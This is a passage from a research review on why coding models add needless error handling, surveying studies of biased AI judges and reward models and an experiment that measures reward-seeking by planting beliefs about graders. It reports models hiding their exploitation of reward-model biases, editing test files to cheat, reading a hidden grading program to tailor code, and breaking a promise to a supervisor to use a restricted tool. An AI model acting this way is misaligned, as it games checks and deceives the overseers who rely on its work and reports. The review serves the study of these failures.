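A bare claim of correctness made the judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs. For correct programs, the claim raised the larger Llama model's acceptance rate by 25 to 34 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 5 to 8.

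The unused function comes closest to a needless check. For each language, the researchers hand-picked ten working functions that had solved other contest problems, then inserted a randomly chosen one at the top of each program. In Python, the added functions averaged 220 characters and the original programs 346. The researchers did not choose the functions for any checks or error handling they contained.

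Across all six judges and five languages, the unused function changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for the comment that misdescribed the task. This average ignores whether accuracy rose or fell, which varied between judges. In the four languages of the main results, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs fell by 2.9 to 7.0 points, while Gemini's rose by 1.9 to 4.7 points. Moon and colleagues suggest that the extra length made the code more appealing while the irrelevant function raised doubts, and that the two effects partly cancelled out.

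They then added up to eight unused functions to the Python programs, with Gemini as the only judge. With eight, Gemini accepted 89.3% of the correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. The additions lengthened the programs from about 350 characters to nearly 2,000, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length. Gemini had already become more lenient after a single added function, so GPT-4o might have reacted differently to eight.

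When asked to write test cases before giving its verdict, Gemini still accepted more programs of both kinds if they contained an unused function, and its average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

It is hard to predict from these results how a judge would treat a guard. A guard is part of the working code and looks relevant, whereas an unused function is visibly unrelated to the task and can be found with standard tools. The judges also had to decide whether a program was correct. A needless guard usually leaves a correct program correct, so it might not affect that verdict even if the judge would prefer the guarded version in a direct comparison.

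### Notes about tone and length

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept the code the same and varied the judge's prompt. The study used 5,352 pairs of answers to tasks in writing code, repairing code and writing tests. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge had to choose the better one. In most conditions, the prompt included a note describing the first answer, for example as confident in tone or as a refined revision.

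For two small open models from the Qwen family, the researchers ran the pairs in both orders. This makes it possible to calculate how often a note attracted the judge. If the judge is right in a share a of cases when the correct answer comes first, and in a share b when it comes second, it chooses the first answer in (a + 1 − b) / 2 of all cases. A judge with no preference for either position would score 50%. For the code-writing tasks, the results are:

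| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose it | Qwen3-4B chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| Confident in tone | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 85.1% | 55.6% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 29.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen2.5-Coder almost always chose the answer with the confident label, whether or not it was correct. Qwen3-4B's choices shifted in the same directions but by less, and its figures are less certain because it gave a usable verdict in only about half of these cases. The researchers also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct answer first. In the code-writing cases, it chose correctly 80.0% of the time with no label, 88.9% with the confident label and 70.0% with the label about detail.

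The study's design includes a condition very close to performative caution, in which the comments around one answer assert that it "definitely handles edge cases". But the prompts Zhao and colleagues published for this condition contain only a general note about tone. The results therefore show that judges favour an answer described as confident. They don't show how judges respond to a claim about edge cases or to code that handles them.

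Zhao and colleagues did not lengthen any code, so their result for detail does not necessarily contradict the leniency that Gemini showed towards longer programs. A judge could be put off by a label that calls an answer long and still prefer longer answers when there is no label.

These notes were also part of the judge's instructions, which a coding model normally can't write. It can write comments in its own code, so the comment Moon and colleagues added claiming the code was correct is closer to something a model could learn to write.

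When Zhao and colleagues ran the same code-writing cases twice, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same verdict both times in 58.6% of them without a note and 86.1% with the confident label. This matters for training because random errors in a judge's scores tend to average out over many examples, while a consistent bias keeps pushing the model in one direction. A consistent judge may therefore be a more harmful grader than an erratic one if it consistently favors confident language.

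### AI reviewers that demand error handling

A judge could also encourage needless error handling by marking down code that lacks it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Tong and Zhang found that their AI evaluator was too strict on partially correct code because it required unnecessary error handling.

This is the most direct evidence that a judge can have the preference the explanation requires. When a judge compares two programs, penalising the one without an unnecessary handler has the same effect as rewarding the one that has it. But this was one of several failure patterns in a single evaluator from 2024, which was judging whether code was correct, not scoring it to train a model.

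Later studies find that AI reviewers are often too strict in general. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models had to decide whether code met its requirements, explain the decision and propose a fix. They often rejected correct code and accepted faulty code less often. The researchers addressed this by running the proposed fix alongside the original code to check whether the complaint was justified.

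More recent models can be just as strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a benchmark by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. The models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

An agent that must satisfy such a reviewer before it can finish has a reason to add whatever the reviewer asks for. If the reviewer complains about errors that cannot occur, the agent will add needless checks, even though nobody was impressed by how careful the code looks. None of these results separates complaints about impossible errors from other mistaken complaints, so the size of this effect is unknown.

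### The known preferences of reward models

Reward models matter most to the explanation because, in training on human preferences, their scores directly shape the coding model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them in a suitable way, using pairs of answers written to differ in one feature and measuring which answer the models preferred. Overall, reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. The paper tested length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but not error handling.

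Part of the preference for longer answers comes from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among those human raters chose. It also cites a study of rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In that study, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that an answer meets by leaving something out.

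This could easily carry over to code. A rubric might award a point for handling invalid input but none for avoiding needless handlers. A model trained on it could gain by adding checks everywhere, since it would lose no points for useless ones. This is an inference from rubrics in general, and the cited result does not concern error handling.

Developers know about the bias towards length, but correcting it is difficult. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove it from several reward models. In one model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark outside the data used for the correction.

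Results on ordinary text may not hold for code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested judges and reward models on code completion, coding chats and requested edits. Performance on these tasks correlated only weakly with scores on established judge benchmarks. For example, a model that led RewardBench ranked mid-range on completion and edits. Some newer work on reward-model bias excludes code. To study cases where style and preference conflict, *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from a large collection of human preferences, keeping only the examples without code.

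Older work suggests that graders are also bad at judging security from the code alone. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), people and models compared pairs of code samples for security. The people did poorly, and some models called up to 47.3% of the pairs equally insecure even though they were told to choose the more secure sample. Graders who can't tell which sample is safer may pick the one that looks safer, though the study did not test this.

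Two lists of grader preferences include defensive or redundant code, but neither measures what real graders prefer. The preference for redundant HTML wrappers in *Diff Mining* (2026) comes from a set of biases that researchers invented for an auditing exercise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the experimenters planted the preference for "try" and "except".

To test whether real graders prefer code that looks careful, researchers would have to vary only the error handling, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did with length and jargon. They would also have to control for length, since guards add lines. Some of the guards would have to be necessary, so that researchers could distinguish a preference for guards in general from good judgment about when code needs them.

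### Students checking contest programs

The best-known experiment on whether training makes code harder for people to judge is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human preferences, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming-contest problems. They had people check its programs before and after the training.

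The ten evaluators were engineering and computer-science students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. After the model's training, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they mistook its wrong programs for correct ones 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6%. They put at least as much effort into checking the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

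For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Because the reward was based on passing tests and not directly on human preferences, the result supports the explanation that models learn bad habits from weak tests at least as much as it supports the explanation that people prefer code that looks careful.

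The evaluators' methods are more relevant to performative caution. They often began by looking for lines that might fail on an edge case, such as reading beyond the end of a list. The trained model's programs had fewer of these easily spotted errors. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed.

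A guard could well reassure a reader who is looking for unhandled edge cases, even if it does nothing. But Wen and colleagues did not count guards, and a program that no longer reads past the end of a list has improved in that respect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the experiment in a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training software had cut off about a third of the programming problems partway through and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens (short pieces of text). That limit favors dense code, which could explain why the programs became harder to read.

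The critics' main evidence concerns the study's other task, answering questions about long stories. The software had cut most stories so short that the remaining text did not contain the answer. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

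Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people, so the evaluators' measured errors on those programs still stand. It is uncertain whether ordinary training would produce similar programs.

### How maintainers treat agents' pull requests

Maintainers who review agents' pull requests are more realistic graders of code than students with a time limit. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in popular Python projects from the AIDev dataset. It found that agents' code was more redundant, but reviewers reacted more mildly to it than to people's code. The paper concludes that reviewers "do not punish this behavior".

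To measure redundancy, they compared each new function with every function already in the project and scored the similarity of the closest match. The highest score in each pull request averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. To measure reviewers' reactions, they used a language model to sort review comments by emotion. Comments on agents' pull requests contained more neutral language, joy and sadness, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

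The data do not fully support the conclusion. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in a single project, while the emotion data come from 3,858 across many projects. Huang and colleagues did not test whether reviewers reacted differently to the more redundant pull requests. People may also write more neutrally about a program's work than about a colleague's, whatever its quality. And a duplicate function is a different kind of clutter from a needless check.

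The reasons that maintainers give for rejecting pull requests are more direct evidence. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests from AIDev, 109 for each of five agents and 109 by people. They recorded one main reason for each:

| Main reason for rejection | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 69.0% | 62.4% |
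| Another solution chosen | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Too large | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| More complex than warranted | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Only one of the 545 pull requests by agents was rejected mainly for needless complexity, and eight were rejected mainly for their size. Even excluding the 69% without a reason, needless complexity was the main reason in only about one in 170.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 600 other rejected pull requests. Of these, 228 received no meaningful human review, 142 duplicated other work and 99 failed the project's automatic checks. The category closest to clutter is unwanted features, which includes excessive or unnecessary changes and accounts for 24.

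Maintainers merged 71.5% of the full set of 33,596 agents' pull requests, and the ones they did not merge tended to be larger. Surplus code might therefore slightly reduce the chance of a merge by making a pull request larger. But large pull requests often attempt harder tasks, and Ehsani and colleagues did not separate the effects of size and difficulty. Failed automatic checks were more clearly a disadvantage, and each one lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

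Reviewers also tolerate missing error handling. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Maintainers merged most of these changes with few edits, although some lacked error handling or relied on deprecated packages. So reviewers may rarely complain about clutter more because they review lightly in general than because they like careful-looking code.

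The developers who rated the runs in ParanoiaEval were much less tolerant of needless precautions, but they knew which ones were needless and their task was to rate the work closely. A busy maintainer may not think one extra check is worth arguing about.

Studies of rejected pull requests can also miss complaints that maintainers make. A maintainer who dislikes a needless check can ask the agent to remove it, or delete it and merge the rest, and neither response appears among the reasons for rejection.

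## An experiment on whether models code to please the grader

A model might write defensive code because it believes graders prefer it, whether or not they do. In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a test for this behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They gave models false beliefs about what graders like and compared the code the models then wrote. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely late in its training than early in it. But the o3 results average error handling with two unrelated matters of style, so they don't show how much of the change came from error handling.

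This behaviour is reward-seeking, the stronger version of the explanation based on graders. The experiment would not detect the weaker version, in which handlers become more common only because code with handlers scored well. A model that showed no reward-seeking could therefore still have learned performative caution from its graders.

### A forerunner with invented biases

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to uncover its objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

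Both models were first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, which *Diff Mining* lists in full and describes as false. Fifteen concern code. According to the documents, reward models favor HTML in which redundant tags wrap each element, database queries that fetch every column, and Python variables named in a style that Python programmers avoid. Real reward models have odd biases too. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open reward model favors redundant spacing.

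None of the 15 code biases concerns exception handling, and the two closest to it would encourage less caution. Reward models give higher scores to Swift code that assumes a value is present, even where a safer check would be more appropriate, and lower scores to Kotlin code that uses types allowing for a missing value.

After the reading stage, the researchers trained the models to exploit most of the biases but held back five, which the models had only read about. If the models exploited these five anyway, they had learned something more general than a list of habits. One held-out bias favours Spanish answers that contain a colour word, and another favours legal discussions that end by urging the user to call 911.

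The replica exploited the held-out biases. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and scored each by how many relevant biases it exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. This made it exploit both the biases in the training data and the held-out ones more often. The effect of training it only to imitate high-scoring answers did not carry over to the held-out biases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the original model also acted on its new beliefs about reward models.

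A model can therefore act on a belief about its grader without any reward for that particular behaviour. But none of the held-out biases concerned code, and the researchers had deliberately trained the model to exploit the other biases. The experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one.

The replica also shows why asking a model about its habits may not help. Before its training in concealment, it attributed its unneeded film recommendations to a bias in reward models and cited an Oxford study that appeared in the synthetic documents. After that training, it called the recommendations valuable suggestions. A model that adds needless handlers to please a grader might likewise say they make the code more robust.

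### Planting opposite beliefs

Apollo and OpenAI wanted to find out whether a model had become reward-seeking without anyone training it to be. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt and checking whether the model follows it may not settle this, because a capable model may recognise the test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's style.

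They therefore planted the beliefs through further training on synthetic documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of meetings. The documents described the preferences of four authorities:

- the grader that scores OpenAI's models in training
- the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding tools
- OpenAI's leadership
- European Union law, in the form of an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act"

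The researchers expected EU law to matter least to a model writing code and included it as a control. Each belief had about 4,600 documents, and they matched the amount of text for each authority. The documents described only what the authorities wanted and never how AI models behaved, because otherwise the model could have imitated the models in the documents.

The preferences concerned three choices in Python. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a comprehension, which does the same job in one line. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. Code can handle errors defensively, by catching specific exceptions and returning a fallback, or fail fast, by stopping with an error when something is wrong.

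One of the test tasks was to replace "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences. A defensive solution might look like this:

```python
def replace_bad(sentences):
    try:
        return [s.replace("bad", "good") for s in sentences]
    except (TypeError, AttributeError):
        return []
```

and a fail-fast one like this:

```python
def replace_bad(sentences):
    assert isinstance(sentences, list)
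    return [s.replace("bad", "good") for s in sentences]
```

If one sentence in a list of 100 is missing, the defensive version returns an empty list, which drops the other 99 without a message. The fail-fast version raises an exception that leads the programmer to the missing sentence.

The researchers treat all three choices as matters of style with no correct answer. That is fair for quotation marks, but the two functions above behave differently, and in a permission check the difference could decide who gets access. The measure also covers more than performative caution, because it counts every solution that uses the defensive style, whether the handler deals sensibly with a real failure, hides a failure, or can never run.

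Teaching a model one belief at a time did not work. In an early attempt, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model started writing comprehensions, reasoning that leadership would want to comply with EU law. Similarly, a model whose only aim is to help its users might infer that they share the grader's tastes. The researchers therefore taught each model that two authorities had opposite preferences. For example, one copy was trained to believe that the grader likes defensive code and users like fail-fast code, and another copy was trained to believe the reverse.

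### How the gap works

Let R be the share of a copy's solutions that use defensive error handling. The contrastive gap between the two copies is

gap = R(grader likes defensive, users like fail-fast) − R(grader likes fail-fast, users like defensive)

Suppose the copy that believes the grader likes defensive code uses it in 80% of its solutions, and the other copy uses it in 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that users had more influence. A gap of zero could mean that neither the grader nor users influenced the model, or that both influenced it equally.

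Both copies started with the model's ordinary habits, so those habits largely cancel out in the gap between them. A model that wrapped everything in error handlers regardless of what it believed about the grader would have a gap of zero. The gap therefore measures how much beliefs about the grader can change the code, not how defensive the code is.

Percentage points have a drawback when a rate is near 0% or 100%, since it has little room to move. The researchers therefore mainly report the gap in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability R are R / (1 − R), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

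logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 for one copy and 1 to 1 for the other, so the log-odds gap is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. If the rates were 99% and 96%, they would differ by only three percentage points, but the odds would be 99 to 1 and 24 to 1, still a factor of about four, and the log-odds gap would be 1.42.

The logarithm is infinite at 0% or 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary solution of each kind to every count. With 300 solutions per copy, this changes the gap in the first example only from 1.39 to 1.37.

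### Models with known aims

To check that the method works, the researchers applied it to models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In new situations where the three authorities wanted different things, each version did what its own authority wanted in 67% to 72% of cases.

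On 100 short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. In the comparison between the grader and users, for example, the grader-pleasing version's use of comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points depending on which of the two supposedly liked them.

The method was less successful with the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where the average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this more to the version's training than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader on all four sets and the extra training moved it towards users on each of them. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which authority influences it most.

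The three versions were also easy cases, because the researchers had trained them on examples in which the model reasoned openly about pleasing its authority. Ordinary training may produce something subtler. The researchers acknowledge having to revise the documents and the training method many times before the results became reliable. If the method found no gap in a new model, they would not know whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the planting had failed.

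### The trend in o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, which are versions of the model that OpenAI saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. That training aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three style choices, the six possible pairs of authorities and the two directions of belief. They then measured the coding style of about 300 solutions from each copy in each of 14 evaluations.

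Averaged over the evaluations and the three style choices, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed much less. If o3 had only become more responsive to planted beliefs in general, those gaps could have grown too.

The next table gives the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

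| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding task with a promise to keep | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding task with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises for agents | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

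These figures are levels of confidence that the gap grew, not estimates of how much it grew. They account for chance variation in the solutions but not in training, because each copy was trained only once. The researchers checked the variation from training on a smaller model by repeating one training run five times. The rate of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%, but any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

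The weak results in the fourth row matter most for performative caution. Those tasks are 133 Python exercises that the model solves as an agent, so they are closer than the other tasks to the everyday work in which programmers complain of needless checks. The probability that the gap grew on these exercises ranged from 0.598 to 0.806, and for two of the three pairs it was not much better than even.

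The other ten evaluations place a small coding task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report. The researchers added them because they expected ambiguous situations to make a model reason more about the grader's preferences. In 20 of the 30 comparisons from these tasks, the probability of growth was above 0.95. The average over all 14 evaluations therefore depends heavily on unusual situations and may overstate the effect in routine programming.

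### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint may have followed the planted beliefs more because it recalled them more often while working. When the researchers questioned the copies directly, all four checkpoints could state the grader's supposed preferences almost perfectly. On the ten added tasks, however, the late checkpoint mentioned those preferences more often. Among the solutions with the longest reasoning, they came up in about 11% of those from the late checkpoint and about 1% of those from the early one.

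To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only solutions in which the model correctly recalled a planted preference. The gap still grew against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 0.997. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's solutions on each of the ten added tasks, and none on some tasks. The comparison therefore uses a small and unusual part of the data.

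The trend also held when the researchers measured the gap in percentage points, compared reasoning of similar length, and included the garbled answers left out of the main analysis. The documents about the grader did not become more believable to o3 relative to the others. On a 20-point realism scale, the late checkpoint rated the documents about every authority slightly lower than the early one did.

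A model that became a better programmer might think of the grader's wishes first just because a grader has more to do with code than company leadership or EU law does. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. They argue that the trend in the moral conflicts makes this explanation less likely, but those tasks measure only the style of the model's code, so they don't rule it out.

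A related experiment looked beyond style. The researchers taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. The copies were then given a task that required a restricted tool, but to get the necessary access, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

The late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when the grader supposedly rewarded completion and in 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke it in 40% and 24%. Before any planting, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, so most of the difference between its two rates came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The two checkpoints differed in a similar way on a task that tempted the model to falsify a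 report.

This makes it harder to dismiss the trend as a quirk of code formatting. In one run, a late copy's reasoning included both that leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure and that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise. It then broke the promise by using the tool. The researchers chose this example because it shows the conflict clearly.

### Error handling on its own

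Most of the separate results for error handling come from models other than o3. They follow the same pattern as those for the other two style choices, though less consistently across tasks.

In the check with known aims, each version handled errors on the short Python tasks according to the preferences of the authority it had been trained to please. The leadership-pleasing version produced something very like performative caution. After learning that leadership likes "try" and "except", it planned separate handlers around the input check, the processing of the list and the replacement of the word "bad", because "this precision is what the board expects". The researchers had trained this version to reason about pleasing the board, so its behaviour illustrates performative caution but is not a finding about ordinary models.

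The user-pleasing version also kept to users' preferences most in its error handling. On the tasks with a promise or an ethical dilemma, it still favoured users' preferences over the grader's in error handling, but not in comprehensions or quotation marks. On the programming exercises for agents, it no longer favoured users' preferences in any of the three.

The researchers tested whether the three style choices measure the same tendency. For each model, they checked whether the rivals with large gaps from the main authority on one style choice also had large gaps on the others. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. Most of the correlations for the three trained versions were close to 1, but one was 0.54. Each correlation uses only three data points, one per rival, so a small change in one gap could change it a lot, and the researchers draw no conclusions from any single correlation.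 This analysis did not include o3.

The method also detected differences between models that other people had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks where only the tests determined the reward. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Apollo and OpenAI compared these models with the originals:

| Model | Original, gap for comprehensions | After training that led to cheating |
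|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are averages over the grader's three rivals on the short Python tasks. They concern comprehensions, so the rise from 33 to 86 points does not measure defensive coding. The researchers report the error-handling results in a chart and in words. The gap for error handling was also larger in both cheating models than in the originals, and the increase was especially large in gpt-oss-120b.

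That result makes it harder to separate tests from preferences as causes of performative caution. Redwood's training rewarded only passing tests, yet the models became more responsive to a supposed preference about error handling that had no bearing on those tests. Training on tests could therefore make a model care about its grader in general. If the model also believed that graders like error handlers, it would write more of them, even if that belief were false and no grader had ever rewarded a handler for looking careful.

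However, the effect depends on the setting. In the task with a promise to keep, Kimi K2.5 almost never used "try" and "except", whichever authority supposedly liked them. This was true of both the original and the cheating version. The model's reasoning mentioned a planted preference about error handling in only about 1% of these solutions, so a model can learn what a grader supposedly wants and still not think of it while programming.

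The published trend for o3 averages the three style choices, so it could have risen even if error handling had not changed. For example, if the log-odds gaps for comprehensions and quotation marks each grew by 1.5 and the gap for error handling stayed the same, the average would grow by 1. The close match between style choices in other models makes that less likely, but it can't replace a separate figure for o3.

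Before the researchers planted any beliefs, all four o3 checkpoints used "try" and "except" on the short Python tasks at rates about equally close to the end of the scale. So there is little sign that this part of o3's training made defensive code more common on those tasks, even though it made the model more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. o3 may have acquired its habits before the early checkpoint, which had already been through some training.

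### From planted beliefs to real graders

The planted beliefs show what a model would do if it believed that graders liked defensive code. They don't show that any model does believe this, or that any real grader has this preference, which researchers have yet to test properly. A model could get such a belief from the rewards its solutions earned, or from articles about how developers train AI. It could also form the opposite belief, since programmers' complaints about needless handlers now appear in the text models learn from. Reward-seeking would then make its code less defensive.

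The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the checkpoints had not been through the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. That training might reduce reward-seeking. The researchers fear that it might instead teach a model what safety graders reward and leave the underlying tendency in place, but they tested neither possibility on these checkpoints.

Reward-seeking also occurs in models other than o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites Anthropic's reports on two of its 2026 models. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted its work accordingly. In about 5% of the training attempts Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned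 one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

The o3 checkpoints provide direct evidence of models adapting their code to a grader. In one run, the model found a hidden file containing the grading program and saw that it searched for a particular way of processing text. The task didn't need that technique, but the model added it anyway. To a reviewer who had not seen the grading program, the addition would have looked like clutter. The researchers selected this example as well, and the unneeded code had nothing to do with handling errors.

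## Training models on code quality as well as tests

If graders shape the code that models write, developers could try to remove performative caution by changing what the graders reward. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave this as a reason for how it trained its model SWE-1.5. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) blamed rewards based only on tests for code that is too long and has "excessive try-catch blocks". Their reasoning is close to the argument about silent forks, since good and bad code earn the same reward if both pass the tests.

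Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) also trained a model on code quality in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, as did Cosine with Lumen Outpost, a coding model it sells. Both report gains on an overall quality score, while Cognition published no quality score for SWE-1.5. None of the three gives a separate figure for needless error handling or code security. Cognition and Cosine were also describing their own products.

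### Scoring three versions of a function

A reward for quality has to discourage useless checks without discouraging necessary ones. Take a function that refunds an order in an online shop. The shop's web framework calls it only for customers who have logged in and only after loading the order, so neither value is ever missing. Nothing has yet checked that the order belongs to the customer. A clean version makes that one check:

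```python
def refund(user, order):
    if order.owner_id != user.id:
        raise PermissionError("not this customer's order")
    return payments.refund(order)
```

A cluttered version adds two checks that can never trigger and a handler that hides a failed payment:

```python
def refund(user, order):
    if user is None:
        return None
    if order is None:
        return None
    if order.owner_id != user.id:
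        raise PermissionError("not this customer's order")
    try:
        return payments.refund(order)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Refund failed")
        return None
```

An under-checked version contains only the last line of the clean one, so any customer can trigger a refund of someone else's order.

Suppose the training program has nine ordinary tests, in which customers ask for refunds of their own orders and the payment service works. A tenth test, which some of the rewards below include, requests a refund of another customer's order and requires the function to refuse. With illustrative penalties and bonuses of 0.1, the three versions would score as follows:

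| Reward | Clean | Cluttered | Under-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nine ordinary tests passed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, minus 0.1 per branch | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of all ten tests passed, minus 0.1 per branch | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Zero if any of the ten fails, otherwise 1 minus 0.1 per branch | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Zero if any of the ten fails, otherwise 1 minus 0.1 per bad branch | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
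| Share of nine ordinary tests passed, plus 0.1 per visible precaution | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Penalising every branch (each "if" or "except") ranks the dangerous version first. Adding the tenth test only brings that version level with the clean one, because failing the test lowers the reward by 0.1, and so does including the check needed to pass it. Giving zero reward for any failed test puts the three versions in the right order.

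Even then, the penalty is safe only for checks that the tests cover. If the function needed a second check that no test covered, the model would gain 0.1 by deleting it, just as it would by deleting a useless one. Dipongkor and colleagues found that the tests in the agent-written pull requests they examined rarely ran error-handling code, so a model could often gain by deleting a check the code needs.

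The fifth reward avoids the problem by penalising only the three bad branches. But the grader must know that the framework never passes a missing user, and the function alone doesn't show that. The last reward represents a person or AI judge who treats every precaution as a sign of quality. AI judges can respond to appearance. In Faros AI's *The effort halo*, one gave higher scores to certain coding styles whether or not the code worked.

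### A reward from code checkers

Robeyns and Aitchison built a reward from programs that scan Python code for faults. Their library combines existing checkers with new ones and covers maintainability, security, performance and reliability. It checks for empty, unspecific and over-broad exception handlers, and uses the security checker Bandit to find faults such as unsafe commands and hardcoded passwords. It also penalizes stylistic faults, such as missing type annotations.

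Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity, from 0.5 for a point of information to 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of the weights, then

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

and the full reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The format part only requires the model to present its code in one properly marked block.

By these formulas, if the library rated the cluttered refund function's handler as a medium fault and found nothing else, the quality score would fall from 1 to 0.29 and the reward from 1 to 0.64. The two checks for missing values would probably not lower the reward, because the published list of faults includes nothing like a check that can never trigger. If the library did not detect the missing ownership check in the under-checked version, that version would lose only 0.03 for failing one test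 in ten.

Under these weights, tests have little influence on the score. One finding of the lowest severity lowers the score by 0.17, more than failing half the tests does. A program that did nothing and failed every test could still score 0.7 if the checkers found nothing wrong with it, which is more than a working program with one medium-severity finding would score.

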